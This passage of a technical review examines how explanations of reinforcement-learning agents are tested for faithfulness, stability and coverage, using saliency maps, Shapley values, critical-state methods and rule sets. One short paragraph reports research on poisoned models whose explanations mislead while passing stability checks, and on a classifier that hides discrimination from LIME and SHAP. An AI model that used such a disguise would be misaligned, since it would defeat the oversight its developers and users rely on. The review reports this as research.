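where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. This is the average change in v when input i becomes visible, over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. The values of all the inputs add up to the difference between seeing everything and seeing nothing.

We can calculate it for the lander at speed 0.7 and tilt 0.3. Suppose it fires in 40% of all the states it visits, in 80% of those with a tilt of 0.3, and in all of those with a speed of 0.7. Then

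φ(speed) = ½ × [(1 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.4

φ(tilt) = ½ × [(0.8 − 0.4) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2

If the masks were zeros instead, the same formula would give 1 for speed and 0 for tilt. Tilt gets credit here because it often accompanies a fast descent, even though no amount of tilt could stop the engine from firing at this speed.

Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over real states can give credit to an input that the policy never uses, if it is correlated with one that the policy does use. Drawing the hidden inputs independently avoids this but brings back the impossible combinations. The SHAP software that earlier studies applied to agents draws them independently, so those studies assumed, usually without mentioning it, that the inputs were unrelated. Averaging over real states is the better choice for a researcher who wants to know what information the agent's behaviour reflects,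 but it can mislead one who wants to know which sensors the network uses.

Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a value of v for every subset of the inputs. The lander's eight inputs have 256 subsets, and the basketball game's inputs have 2⁵²⁰. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate both v and the Shapley values from states the agent visits. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network at its optimum gives the exact values for those states. In practice the networks give estimates, so a low fidelity score could come from errors in the estimate or from the attribution method.

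Even an exact attribution of an action does not show which features affect the agent's return. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that turns left at a junction because of a road sign, when turning right would have led to an equally short route. The sign influenced the turn but made no difference to the vehicle's performance. Applying Shapley values to the agent's action values doesn't solve this problem. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the agent earns 8 points from one square regardless of what it can see, but its vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5 because it helps to predict the return, even though it doesn't affect what the agent does.

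### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Another way to avoid impossible inputs is to change the simulated world and let the simulator render the new image. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this to test the conclusions that researchers draw from saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers. In all 46, researchers interpreted a highlighted region as something the agent focused on, and in 40 they also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

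Atrey and colleagues' best-known case is Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks in a wall. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, can destroy bricks from behind. Observers had long believed that agents learn to aim for tunnels, and saliency maps seem to confirm this because they highlight the tunnel. To test this, Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it faded when the pattern moved left and grew stronger when the pattern moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it.

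In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the saliency maps highlight the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the drop was particularly large with random or reset scores. But the strength of the highlight on the score stayed close to its original pattern. Although the maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, they did not show which changes to the score would harm its play.

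They also tested the impression that the agent watches nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the agent and how strongly it was highlighted. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but can't confirm them. The experiments support this, although they cover only two games and one training algorithm. They are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. For example, an agent might respond to tunnels on only one side of the screen. A highlight that fades on the other side would then be correct, and the mistake would be to claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

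### Saliency methods against random maps

In 2021 there was still no computational comparison of how faithful different saliency methods are to game-playing agents. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, provided one, with five methods, four games and 1,000 states per game. Four of the methods mainly differ in how they hide parts of the image. Occlusion covers square patches, Noise Sensitivity blurs small circles, RISE covers many random areas and averages the results, and LIME fits a simple model to the effects of hiding whole regions. (Noise Sensitivity is the method that XRL-Bench calls perturbation saliency.)

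The fifth, SARFA, differs mainly in how it calculates the scores. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because earlier methods highlight anything that changes the agent's estimates, including parts of the scene that are irrelevant to the chosen action. In one of the paper's chess positions, earlier methods highlighted both the white queen and a black pawn. Removing the queen makes every move worse by about the same amount, so the queen doesn't explain why the program prefers one particular move. Removing the pawn improves a different move without affecting the chosen one.

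SARFA first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1, so that only their relative sizes matter. Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share when the researcher hides a feature. For the queen it is close to zero. SARFA then compares the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, D, and computes K = 1/(1 + D). (This K has nothing to do with the number of masked inputs.) For the pawn, K is low because the balance among the other moves shifts. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

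S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

If Δp is 0.5 and the other actions are unaffected, K is 1 and S is 0.67. If K falls to 0.1, S falls to 0.17. When an agent has only two actions, as in Cart Pole and Flappy Bird, only one action remains once the chosen one is set aside. Its share is always 1, so K is always 1 and half of the method has no effect. XRL-Bench's results for SARFA in those two games are therefore a poor test of its design.

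Puri and colleagues checked SARFA against 100 chess puzzles in which three strong players had marked the important pieces, and it matched the players' choices better than the two earlier methods did. As Huber and colleagues point out, this measures agreement with human reasoning and not with the agent's. A program could find the right move for reasons that no human player would mark. (Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people solve puzzles.)

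Huber and colleagues began with a check that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and drew a new saliency map after each step. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change greatly when the learned weights are replaced. Most of the methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity failed because its maps changed little when the output layer was random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the action. The method adds up changes across all actions. When Huber and colleagues made it count only the chosen action, its maps depended much more on the weights. A map that passes this check may still be incorrect, because the check only tests whether the map depends on what the agent learned.

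The fidelity test used by Huber and colleagues starts with every pixel hidden and reveals about 1.2% of them at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. It plots the network's output for the original action as pixels are revealed. A larger area under this curve is better, because it reflects a faster rise in the output. They measured two outputs, the action value and the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. They hid pixels with either black or random colours. The table gives the results for the advantage in Pac-Man.

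| Method | Hidden with black | Hidden with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Occlusion | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| LIME (best of three versions on black) | 0.94 | −0.44 |
| RISE | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA is the best method when masked pixels are filled with black and the worst when they are filled with random colours, where it scores below a map of random numbers. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat all five methods when random colours were used and scores were based on the advantage. Huber and colleagues had tuned the methods' settings on this same test, so poor settings probably don't explain the results.

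The cause seems to be that some methods alter inputs in the same way as the test. SARFA and Occlusion used black to create their maps, and they did well when the test also used black. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA use noise instead, its Pac-Man score with random colours rose to 1.12, and its scores with black fell to about the level of the random map. A good score therefore shows that a map predicts the effect of one kind of change, but the map may predict the effect of another kind badly. The same concern would apply to a test that scored Shapley values by hiding inputs with the averages used to calculate them.

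No method performed best in every test. When inputs were masked with black, SARFA was best for the advantage in three of the four games, while Occlusion did well for the action value. This fits their designs, since SARFA ignores anything that makes all actions better or worse. Other methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, which indicates how well the game is going, but Huber and colleagues saw no SARFA map that did.

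Later work still uses tests of this kind. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces VisionMask, which trains a network to draw a separate map for each possible action. The paper evaluates VisionMask partly by revealing the highlighted pixels and partly by checking whether the agent's actions can be reproduced from the highlighted regions alone. Huber and colleagues' results are a reason to report such tests with several ways of hiding pixels and with a random map for comparison.

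### Critical moments

Some explanations score time steps instead of inputs to identify which steps decided an episode's outcome. To test these explanations, researchers change the agent's actions at those steps and measure the effect on its reward. The simulator computes the states that follow, so the test uses only states that the environment can produce.

EDGE, a method from 2021, learns from recorded episodes to predict the final reward and identifies the steps with the most influence on the prediction. To test it, its developers took the longest unbroken run among the top-ranked steps, replayed the episode up to that point, substituted random actions during the run, and then let the agent finish. *RICE* (2024) scores a similar test as

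log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the change in final reward, d_max is the largest such change, l is the number of steps with random actions, and L is the length of the episode. The second term penalises explanations that mark long stretches. If random actions in 10 of 200 steps cause half the maximum change, the score is log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. If it takes 100 steps to cause the maximum change, the score is only about 0.7. EDGE's original score has the opposite sign, so a reader comparing papers has to check whether high or low is good.

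Cheng and colleagues note that EDGE and similar methods depend on the quality of the recorded episodes and have limited ability to assess states outside them. StateMask, from 2023, learns by interacting with the environment instead. It trains a second network to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one, while keeping the total reward close to the agent's own. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the agent's action. In Pong, these occur mainly when the ball approaches the agent's paddle, since the agent can move at random while the ball flies away.

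The StateMask paper tested its method in ten games. Random actions at the steps StateMask classified as unimportant changed the return by 5% on average and by 15% at most. In Pong, random actions at its critical steps cut the agent's win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for EDGE's critical steps and less than one for the steps with the highest estimated state value. StateMask outperformed EDGE partly because it learns from the effects of random actions, which are also what the test measures.

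Saulières still uses EDGE as the example for this kind of explanation, and lists later methods that pick out important states or actions. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that EDGE gives no statistical guarantee of how accurate its importance estimates are. It also contrasts the random-action test with an older one, in which an attacker alters the agent's observations at the chosen steps to trick it into bad actions. Random actions take much less computation, but they can understate the danger of a step. If one of the lander's four commands would cause a crash and the other three are harmless, a random choice crashes the craft only a quarter of the time.

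*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) scores how critical a state is by how much a small, well-chosen error raises the estimated risk of failure. It trains an adversary to find the disturbance to the agent's action, within a fixed size limit, that makes failure as likely as possible. This can identify states where a slight error in the wrong direction would make the agent fail, even if most errors of that size would do no harm.

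## Whether explanations stay the same under small changes

Stability tests make much smaller changes to the agent's inputs than masking tests do, and they check whether the explanation changes rather than the action. Suppose an explanation method attributes the lander's action to descent speed in one state and to tilt in an almost identical one, even though the agent does the same thing for the same reason in both. An engineer who sees the explanation for only one of these states will trust an answer that slight sensor noise could have changed.

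### Relative Input Stability

The usual measure for feature attributions is *Relative Input Stability* (RIS), which Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues introduced for classifiers in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022). The researcher adds slight noise to a state x to get many nearby states x′, computes the attributions e(x) and e(x′), and takes the largest ratio between the relative change in the attribution and the relative change in the input:

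RIS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The divisions inside the bars apply to each input separately, and the bars combine the results into one number, for example the square root of the sum of their squares. The floor ε, a small constant, prevents division by zero when the two states are nearly identical. Despite the metric's name, a lower score is better.

Suppose a state's two inputs change from (1.00, 2.00) to (1.01, 2.00), and their attributions change from (0.50, 0.10) to (0.55, 0.20). The first input changes by 1% and the second stays the same, so the denominator is 0.01. The first attribution grows by 10% and the second by 100%, so the numerator is √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1.005, and the score is about 100. Using only the first attribution would give a score of 10. Nearly all the measured instability comes from the input with the smaller attribution,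 even though the ranking of the inputs stays the same.

An older measure, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, uses absolute changes and gives about 11 here. Agarwal and colleagues switched to percentages to compare methods whose scores differ greatly in size. But with percentages, attributions close to zero can dominate the result. An attribution of exactly zero leaves the formula undefined, because the floor applies only to the denominator.

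### Scores for seven attribution methods

Xiong and colleagues include RIS in their benchmark, alongside the four masking and noise metrics.

| Method | Basketball game | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 1.02 | 2.65 | 30.7 | 11.4 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | 2.62 | 21.1 | 7.36 | 0.375 | 0.044 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 0.659 | 5.49 |
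| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 2.80 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 0.109 | 0.758 |
| SARFA | 1.07 | 6.41 | 54.2 | 10.4 | 0.653 | 2.29 |
| Perturbation saliency | 1.36 | 4.88 | 54.7 | 11.9 | 0.649 | 3.57 |
| TabularLIME | 1.90 | 2.87 | 34.1 | 14.7 | – | – |

*Relative Input Stability, rounded (low is good).*

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the most stable and that perturbation-based methods do poorly. The Cart Pole results fit this conclusion well, since SARFA and perturbation saliency score about four times as high as integrated gradients, and higher scores mean less stability. Results from other environments fit it less well. SARFA is second best in the basketball game, and GradientSHAP, which uses gradients, is the worst method in both Atari games, with a score on Pong about 125 times DeepSHAP's. GradientSHAP relies on random sampling, so some of its instability may come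 from the sampling rather than the change in the input.

Scores are comparable only within a column. The worst method on Breakout scores 0.659 and the best on Cart Pole scores 13.7, but this doesn't show that explanations of the Cart Pole agent are twenty times less stable. Relative changes depend on where each input has its zero. If the lander drifts from 0.01 to 0.02 units right of the pad's centre, its horizontal position changes by 100%. If position is measured from a point one unit further left, the same drift is from 1.01 to 1.02, a change of only 1%. If no other input changes, the second choice of zero makes RIS about 100 times higher for the same agent, movement and attributions. The environments also differ in how many inputs they have and how many have attributions near zero. The score also depends on how many neighbours the researcher tries, because it is the maximum over them,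 so trying more can raise it but not lower it.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which is not specific to agents, proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how stable an attribution is under small random noise, where 1 means that the attribution doesn't change. The fixed range makes scores easier to read, but the same amount of noise can still be more disruptive in one environment than in another.

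### When the explanation should change

A method that gives every state the same attribution has a perfect RIS of 0 but explains nothing. Noise Sensitivity partly shares this problem, since its maps barely changed when Huber and colleagues randomised the network's output layer. Researchers should therefore read stability together with fidelity. In Flappy Bird, DeepSHAP is the most stable method but, like every method except TabularSHAP, it does worse than chance on the masking test.

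A faithful explanation method will get a bad stability score near a decision boundary, because a tiny change in the state changes the action and the explanation should change with it. For example, a simplified lander might fire its main engine when 3 × speed + tilt exceeds 2. At a speed of 0.50 and a tilt of 0.51, the sum is 2.01 and the engine fires. At the same tilt and a speed of 0.49, the sum is 1.98 and the engine stays off.

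The 2018 measure already had a partial remedy, which Agarwal and colleagues kept. It compares only inputs that the classifier puts in the same class, which for an agent means states in which it takes the same action. The formula that Xiong and colleagues print omits this condition, so a method can score worse because its explanation changed when the agent's action did. This may be one reason for the high scores on Cart Pole, where an agent that balances the pole well keeps switching between left and right. When actions are continuous, the researcher also has to decide how similar two actions must be to count as the same.

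A researcher can map where the action stays the same instead of sampling neighbours and discarding those with a different action. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) do this in *STACHE* for environments with discrete states. Their search starts from one state and finds the whole connected region in which the agent chooses the same action, along with the smallest changes to the state that alter the action. They present the region as an explanation, but it would also be a natural set of neighbours for a stability test.

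Even the same action can have different causes. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes of points and found neighbours that it assigned to the same class although its internal activity for them resembled its activity for the other class. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, and they propose two variants of RIS with the same numerator:

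- *Relative Representation Stability* divides by the relative change in the activity of the network's hidden layers.
- *Relative Output Stability* divides by the absolute change in the network's output scores, so it needs no access to the inside of the network.

In the worked example, the numerator was 1.005. If the agent's action values changed by 0.5 between the two states, Relative Output Stability would be about 2, because the network's output changed along with the explanation. If they changed by 0.001, it would be about 1,000. This measure is a better test of whether a change in the explanation was justified, but it depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the action values by ten and makes the score ten times lower, although the best policy stays the same.

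Agarwal and colleagues compared seven methods, including random attributions as a control, on three datasets about credit, bail and income. They used 100 test points per dataset and 50 neighbours per point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by the two new variants. The changes to the denominator don't solve the problem of the constant explanation, which still scores 0 on all three metrics.

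If an attack changes which parts of an image an agent responds to, an accurate saliency map should change too. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark in which researchers alter the images that control agents receive to disrupt their behaviour. On a task where an arm reaches for a target, the researchers covered one patch of the image at a time and measured how much the policy's action changed, with and without an attack. The resulting saliency maps shifted under attack because the policy had begun to respond to different parts of the image. The published comparison covers a single frame of one task, so it can't establish how common such shifts are.

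### Repeated runs and consecutive frames

Some methods give different explanations for exactly the same state because they rely on random samples. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* treats identical explanations for identical inputs as a separate requirement, called identity. RIS doesn't separate this randomness from sensitivity to the input. If rerunning a method on one state changes its attributions by 5%, a neighbour that differs by 0.1% will produce a score of about 50 even if the method isn't sensitive to the input at all. Researchers should therefore rerun the method on unchanged states first.

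The clearest measurements of this come from supervised learning. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated runs of SHAP can disagree about the same input even when the model is confident in its prediction. Only some metrics show this disagreement, so the paper compares it with the disagreement that randomised explanations would produce. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each method repeatedly and measures how far the features' score distributions overlap. If speed always scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and tilt between 0.1 and 0.2, the scores vary but every run ranks speed above tilt. Measuring overlap is closer to what a reader needs than RIS, which gave a bad score to an unchanged ranking in the worked example.

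Beechey and Şimşek train networks on noisy samples to estimate an agent's Shapley values. Once trained, a network can return the same attribution every time for a given state, so users would not see it vary between runs. Retraining the network from scratch might still produce different attributions.

Surrogate trees can vary even more visibly. *Approximation Trees* (2018) copied the same classifier 100 times and found that a standard procedure produced a different six-layer tree almost every time. The paper's own method draws more samples until the best question at each branch is statistically clear. A full six-layer tree has 31 questions, so even if each had a 95% chance of being repeated, the whole tree would recur in only about 20% of runs (0.95³¹). This is a strict measure, since a small shift in one threshold counts as a different tree. VIPER also grows its trees from sampled states,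 so two engineers who run it on the same agent could get different explanations.

RIS needs numerical scores, so it can't compare trees or rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* defines the *syntactic distance* between two sets of rules for an action as one minus the fraction of distinct rules that appear in both sets. If one run gives three rules for firing the main engine and another gives two of those plus a new one, the sets share two of four distinct rules, so the distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. Differently worded rules can produce the same actions, so the paper also defines a semantic distance. It uses both distances to follow agents through training and to compare agents.

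Stability from one frame to the next matters more for agents than for classifiers because, as Atrey and colleagues note, people use saliency maps to judge an agent's behaviour over many frames. A researcher could compute RIS with the next state in place of x′. But some sudden changes in the attribution are correct, since leg contact may become important as soon as one of the lander's legs touches the ground. It would be fairer to look for jumps in the attribution between frames in which the action and the action values hardly change. Few measurements of this kind appear to have been published for agents.

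### Agents trained again from another seed

A number called the *seed* controls the random initial weights and the random events during training. If agents that differ only in their seed get similar explanations, a researcher has some reason to generalise from one agent to the training method.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained five agents with PPO on each of six Atari games. They drew saliency maps for 100 images per game and compared every pair of agents on every image. The average correlation over these 6,000 comparisons was 0.924, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The maps did change with the discount factor. In Breakout, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 responded mainly to the ball, while agents with 0.9999, which gives distant rewards more weight, responded to the display of remaining lives.

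Some of the agreement may have little to do with learning. Guo and colleagues found that maps of untrained networks had a correlation of 0.170 with a model of where human players look, because even random networks respond to conspicuous parts of an image. After training, the correlation was 0.320. The correlation between untrained networks would be a useful baseline for the 0.924. The saliency method also blurs small areas in the same way as the method that failed Huber and colleagues' test with random weights.

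Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared whole objects instead of pixels. They added up the saliency of each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 images to get a profile for each agent. They compared 40 agents per game, ten from each of four training algorithms. On a scale from 0 (no separation between algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), the profiles scored 0.80 in Pong, 0.90 in Breakout, 0.88 in Space Invaders and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. Agents trained with the same algorithm had much more similar profiles than agents trained with different ones, and three other saliency methods gave the same overall result.

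The profiles also predicted behaviour. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of DQN and its variant collapsed, while those of PPO and A2C hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, because a method that only highlighted bright objects would not have separated the two groups. However, because the profiles are averages, a stable profile can hide maps that flicker from frame to frame.

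Agents that behave identically can get different explanations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal taxi driver, changing only the random seed. The taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A model checker, a program that checks every situation a policy can reach, proved that 82 of the networks behaved identically on this task. But gradient-based explanations ranked the importance of the ten inputs differently across these networks. The paper lists 21 networks that shared their exact ranking with at least one other, in nine groups. All 21 have the same top five inputs, including fuel and the taxi's two coordinates, so most of their differences are in the order of less important inputs.

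Gross and colleagues conclude that several explanations can be equally valid for the same behaviour. They then took five networks with identical behaviour and different rankings, and raised the number of jobs to seven. Two networks never completed all seven, and the others succeeded with probabilities of 0.18, 0.94 and 1. This suggests that the networks did differ, so different attributions for agents that act alike are not necessarily errors. The agents may act differently in states that the original task never reaches. The experiment doesn't show that the rankings could have predicted which networks would fail.

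### Inputs altered to change only the explanation

Tests with random noise may miss the small changes that alter an explanation most. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work on classifiers in which researchers searched for tiny changes to the input that leave the output nearly the same but greatly alter the attribution. The attacks exploit a common type of network whose output is made of flat pieces joined at edges. The output is continuous across an edge, but its slope, which gradient methods rely on, can change abruptly.

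For example, suppose the lander's network outputs 3 × speed or 3 × tilt, whichever is larger. At a speed of 0.501 and a tilt of 0.500, the output is 1.503, and the gradient attributes it entirely to speed. If speed falls to 0.499 and tilt stays the same, the output is 1.500, and the gradient attributes it entirely to tilt. The explanation has reversed, although the output has changed by only 0.2%. Both gradients are correct at their own points, so the mistake is treating the slope at one point as the reason for the action.

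*Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations* (Huai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) extended such attacks to agents and also studied *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the model instead of the input. A poisoned model can pass a stability test even though its explanations are misleading. For classifiers, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model that discriminates on real data while LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations of it. Such explanations could still be stable.

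## How much of the behaviour an explanation covers

An explanation can be correct and stable but leave out most of what the agent does. Suppose an engineer is given only the rule that the lander fires its main engine when it is low and falling fast. The rule may hold every time it applies, but it doesn't cover the side engines or the earlier part of the flight. Researchers call this a lack of completeness, a word they use in at least three senses.

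| Sense | What the researcher calculates |
|---|---|
| Additive completeness | The gap between the quantity explained and the sum of its parts (zero is best) |
| Coverage | States in which the explanation gives an action ÷ all sampled states |
| Disclosure | Real influences that the explanation includes ÷ all real influences the researcher has established |

A high score in one sense of coverage implies little about the others. For example, the attribution for a single decision can add up exactly but cover only one state out of thousands.

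### Sums that are exact but uninformative

For additive completeness, the gap is |q − q₀ − Σ e(i)|, where q is the quantity explained, such as an action value, q₀ is the starting value before any part is added, and e(i) is the score of part i. Shapley values have a gap of zero by definition. The gap is also zero for a reward decomposition in which the agent's action value is the sum of its parts, with q₀ = 0.

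Suppose the lander is close to the ground and has two commands worth considering. With both kinds of fuel combined, its predicted values might be:

| | Landing | Shaping | Fuel | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire main engine | 5 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | +1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |

Both sums are exact, and the agent fires because firing totals 6 and doing nothing totals 5. Landing is worth nearly as much if the agent does nothing, so the two commands differ more in shaping, the step-by-step guidance. Without shaping, firing would total 3 (5 − 2) and doing nothing would total 4, so the agent would do nothing. A reader who sees only the values for firing would probably conclude that the agent fires to land safely, since landing is the largest part.

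The differences explain the choice better than either sum. Firing gains 3 points from landing and shaping together, more than the 2 points it loses in fuel. Neither gain alone would be enough. But the differences don't show why firing raises the predicted value of landing. The craft may be falling too fast or about to drift off the pad. Reward decomposition divides the value among the designer's goals and doesn't identify which features of the state matter. The components also add up exactly to the agent's total value even if its estimates are badly wrong.

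An exact sum is also easy to achieve. A chart with one bar per command, labelled "total reward", would have a gap of zero but explain nothing. A researcher can make any attribution add up by assigning the remainder to one of the inputs. In the earlier lander example, the two ways of hiding inputs gave speed and tilt different Shapley values, but each pair added up exactly to its own total. A large gap is stronger evidence than an exact sum, because it shows that the listed parts omit or misstate some of the quantity.

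### How often the rules apply

For a set of rules, the simplest measure of coverage is the share of sampled states in which at least one rule applies. Terra and colleagues instead reported the share in which no rule applies. Coverage is useful only together with accuracy. If rules apply in 60% of states and match the agent's action in 90% of those, they correctly describe 54% of its choices.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* measures coverage separately for each action. Its method records the agent's states and actions, translates them into logical statements, and searches for the shortest set of rules that fits them. The *activation rate* of an action a is

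α(a) = (steps at which the agent took a and the rules give a) / (steps at which the agent took a)

If the lander fires its main engine 200 times and the rules predict that action in 150 of those states, the rate is 75%. The formula ignores states in which the rules predict the main engine but the agent does something else, so a rule that always predicts the main engine would score 100%. The learning method discourages such rules, because each example also lists the actions the agent did not take, but the metric doesn't penalise them. Researchers should also report how often the agent takes an action when the rules predict it.

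The paper tested the metrics on agents in a simulated warehouse, where two agents carry requested shelves to delivery points. Each agent sees only a seven-by-seven square of cells. One learned rule makes an agent move forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Over training, the activation rate of the full set of rules rose from about 8% to almost 30%, and it levelled off before the agents' return did.

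A rate of 30% is low for an explanation of a trained agent. The paper defines the rate for a full set of rules as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, and this sum could exceed 100%. If the 30% is such a sum, the rules account for at most 30% of the agents' steps. The set printed for one agent has only ten rules. A reader can study them all in a few minutes but still be unable to account for most of what the agent does.

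The rules work better for some actions than for others. The rate for loading a shelf rose a lot during training, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. The paper attributes this to loading having one clear purpose, whereas an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns. The rate for loading also stayed fairly high when the researchers applied the same rules to agents in a larger warehouse, where the rates for the other actions fell. An engineer could therefore rely on the loading rules more than the average suggests, and on the turning rules less.

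*Feature coverage* is the share of all conditions in the rules that mention a given feature, so it doesn't measure how much behaviour the rules cover. If three of five conditions mention speed, speed has a feature coverage of 60%. In the warehouse, the share for delivery points fell from 25% to 20% during training, while the share for requested shelves rose. To check whether these shares reflected each feature's importance, the researchers randomly changed one feature at a time, for example from carrying a requested shelf to carrying an unwanted one, and recalculated the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what the agent was carrying or the requested shelves, and least when they changed the other agent's position.

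The paper's two distances compare sets of rules with each other. *Syntactic distance* compares their wording, as described in the section on stability. *Semantic distance* compares the actions they give in the same state:

δ(s) = 1 − |A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s)| / |A₁(s) ∪ A₂(s)|,

where A₁(s) and A₂(s) are the actions that the two sets of rules give in state s. If one set gives only the main engine and the other gives either the main or the left engine, the distance is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. Researchers average this over many states. For the two warehouse agents, the syntactic distance stayed high throughout training, while the semantic distance fell for every action except turning right. The agents came to behave more alike even though their rules looked different. Neither distance measures completeness by itself, since two sets of rules that miss the same behaviour can be identical.

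### Choosing which episodes to show

A video of an agent's episode is accurate because it records what the agent did, but the chosen episodes may leave out important behaviour. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) search for a small set of episodes that covers as much variety as possible. Their method, REACT, changes where the agent starts, runs the policy from there, and keeps the starting points that produce the most distinctive episodes. It then recombines and slightly alters those starting points to get new candidates. The standard setting keeps ten episodes and repeats the process 40 times.

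REACT scores an episode on three quantities:

- *Local diversity* is the number of different positions the agent visits, divided by the number of possible positions.
- *Certainty* is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took.
- *Global diversity* is the distance from the episode's path to the nearest other path in the set, divided by the largest possible distance.

The total score is the global diversity plus the distance to the most similar episode, measured in local diversity and certainty. Suppose an episode has a local diversity of 0.10 and a certainty of 0.90, and the most similar one has 0.13 and 0.86. They are √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 apart. With a global diversity of 0.20, the episode scores 0.25. An episode therefore scores well if its certainty is much higher or much lower than that of the other episodes in the set.

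Altmann and colleagues evaluated the final sets with a measure they call fidelity, although "spread of returns" would be more accurate because the measure does not compare an explanation with the policy. It is the average difference between each episode's return and the mean return, with longer episodes counting more. For example, two equally long episodes with returns of 30 and 50 have a mean of 40 and score 10. Two episodes that both return 40 score zero, even if the agent took completely different routes.

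REACT was compared with random starting points and with a search that optimised the spread directly. The agents moved through an empty grid, crossed a grid with holes, or controlled a robot arm that reaches for a target.

| Agent | Random starts | Direct search for spread | REACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Grid with holes | 1.5 | below 0.3 | above 2 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
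| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.5 | 2.5 | about 1.5 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.17 | 0.25 | about 0.17 |

*Approximate spread of returns in the selected episodes.*

REACT did best in both grids and for the least trained robot arm, and the direct search did best for the two more experienced arms. Altmann and colleagues take the grid results as evidence that diversity and certainty are better targets than the spread itself. But the direct search failed to optimise the spread in either grid, ending with a lower spread than random starting points, so these results are weak evidence about whether the spread is a good target. In the empty grid and for the least trained arm, the version of REACT that used global diversity alone did slightly better than the one that used the combined score.

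The last row also shows a weakness of the measure. The fully trained arm reached the target from almost everywhere, so its returns hardly varied whichever episodes the researchers selected. REACT's episodes still covered a visibly larger part of the space than those of the other two methods. They would show a viewer that the arm is reliable even from unusual positions, but the spread of returns does not reflect this.

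A diverse set of videos can mislead viewers about how often each behaviour occurs. If the agent fails from 2% of starting points but four of the ten videos show failures, viewers may overestimate how often it fails. Researchers can avoid this by labelling each video with the share of ordinary episodes that resemble it. Altmann and colleagues did not show the videos to participants, so they did not test whether more varied sets improve people's understanding.

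### Influences that the explanation omits

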